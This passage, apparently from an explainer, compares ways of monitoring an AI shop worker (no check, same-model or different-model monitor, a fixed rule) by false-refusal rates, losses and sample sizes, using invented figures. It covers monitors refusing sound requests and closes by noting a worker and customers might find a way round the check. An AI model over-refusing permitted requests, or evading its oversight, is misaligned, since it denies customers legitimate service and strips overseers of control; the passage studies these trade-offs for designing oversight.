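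| False refusal rate | 0% | 3% | 20% | 5% |
| Earned on sound requests | $4,500 | $4,365 | $3,600 | $4,275 |
| Lost on harmful requests | $2,000 | $1,400 | $900 | $800 |
| Cost of the check | $0 | $150 | $150 | $10 |
| Net profit | $2,500 | $2,815 | $2,550 | $3,465 |

The same-model manager is the better buy, even though the different-model manager catches nearly twice as many harmful requests. The different-model manager also refuses 180 sound requests, which costs the shop $900 in lost earnings, so the shop ends up only $50 better off than with no manager.

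The ranking depends on how much a mistake costs. If each harmful request cost the shop more than about $31, the different-model manager would earn more than the same-model one, because the extra harmful requests it catches would save more money. A snack shop and a laptop shop could therefore run the same experiment, get the same two rates and sensibly choose different managers. The fixed rule ranks first here because the invented numbers make it both cheap and fairly accurate. A real rule would do worse if most harmful requests were plausible stories with no number to check.

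The experiment would also need many mistakes. If each manager faced a separate set of 100 harmful requests, the 25-point gap between their catch rates would be uncertain by about 13 points either way. A good chance of detecting a 10-point gap would require about 350 harmful requests per manager. Giving both managers the same requests should reduce these numbers somewhat. A small shop may still take years to produce that many real mistakes, so most of the evidence would have to come from old and planted requests. The live weeks would mainly show whether the worker and its customers had found a way round the check.
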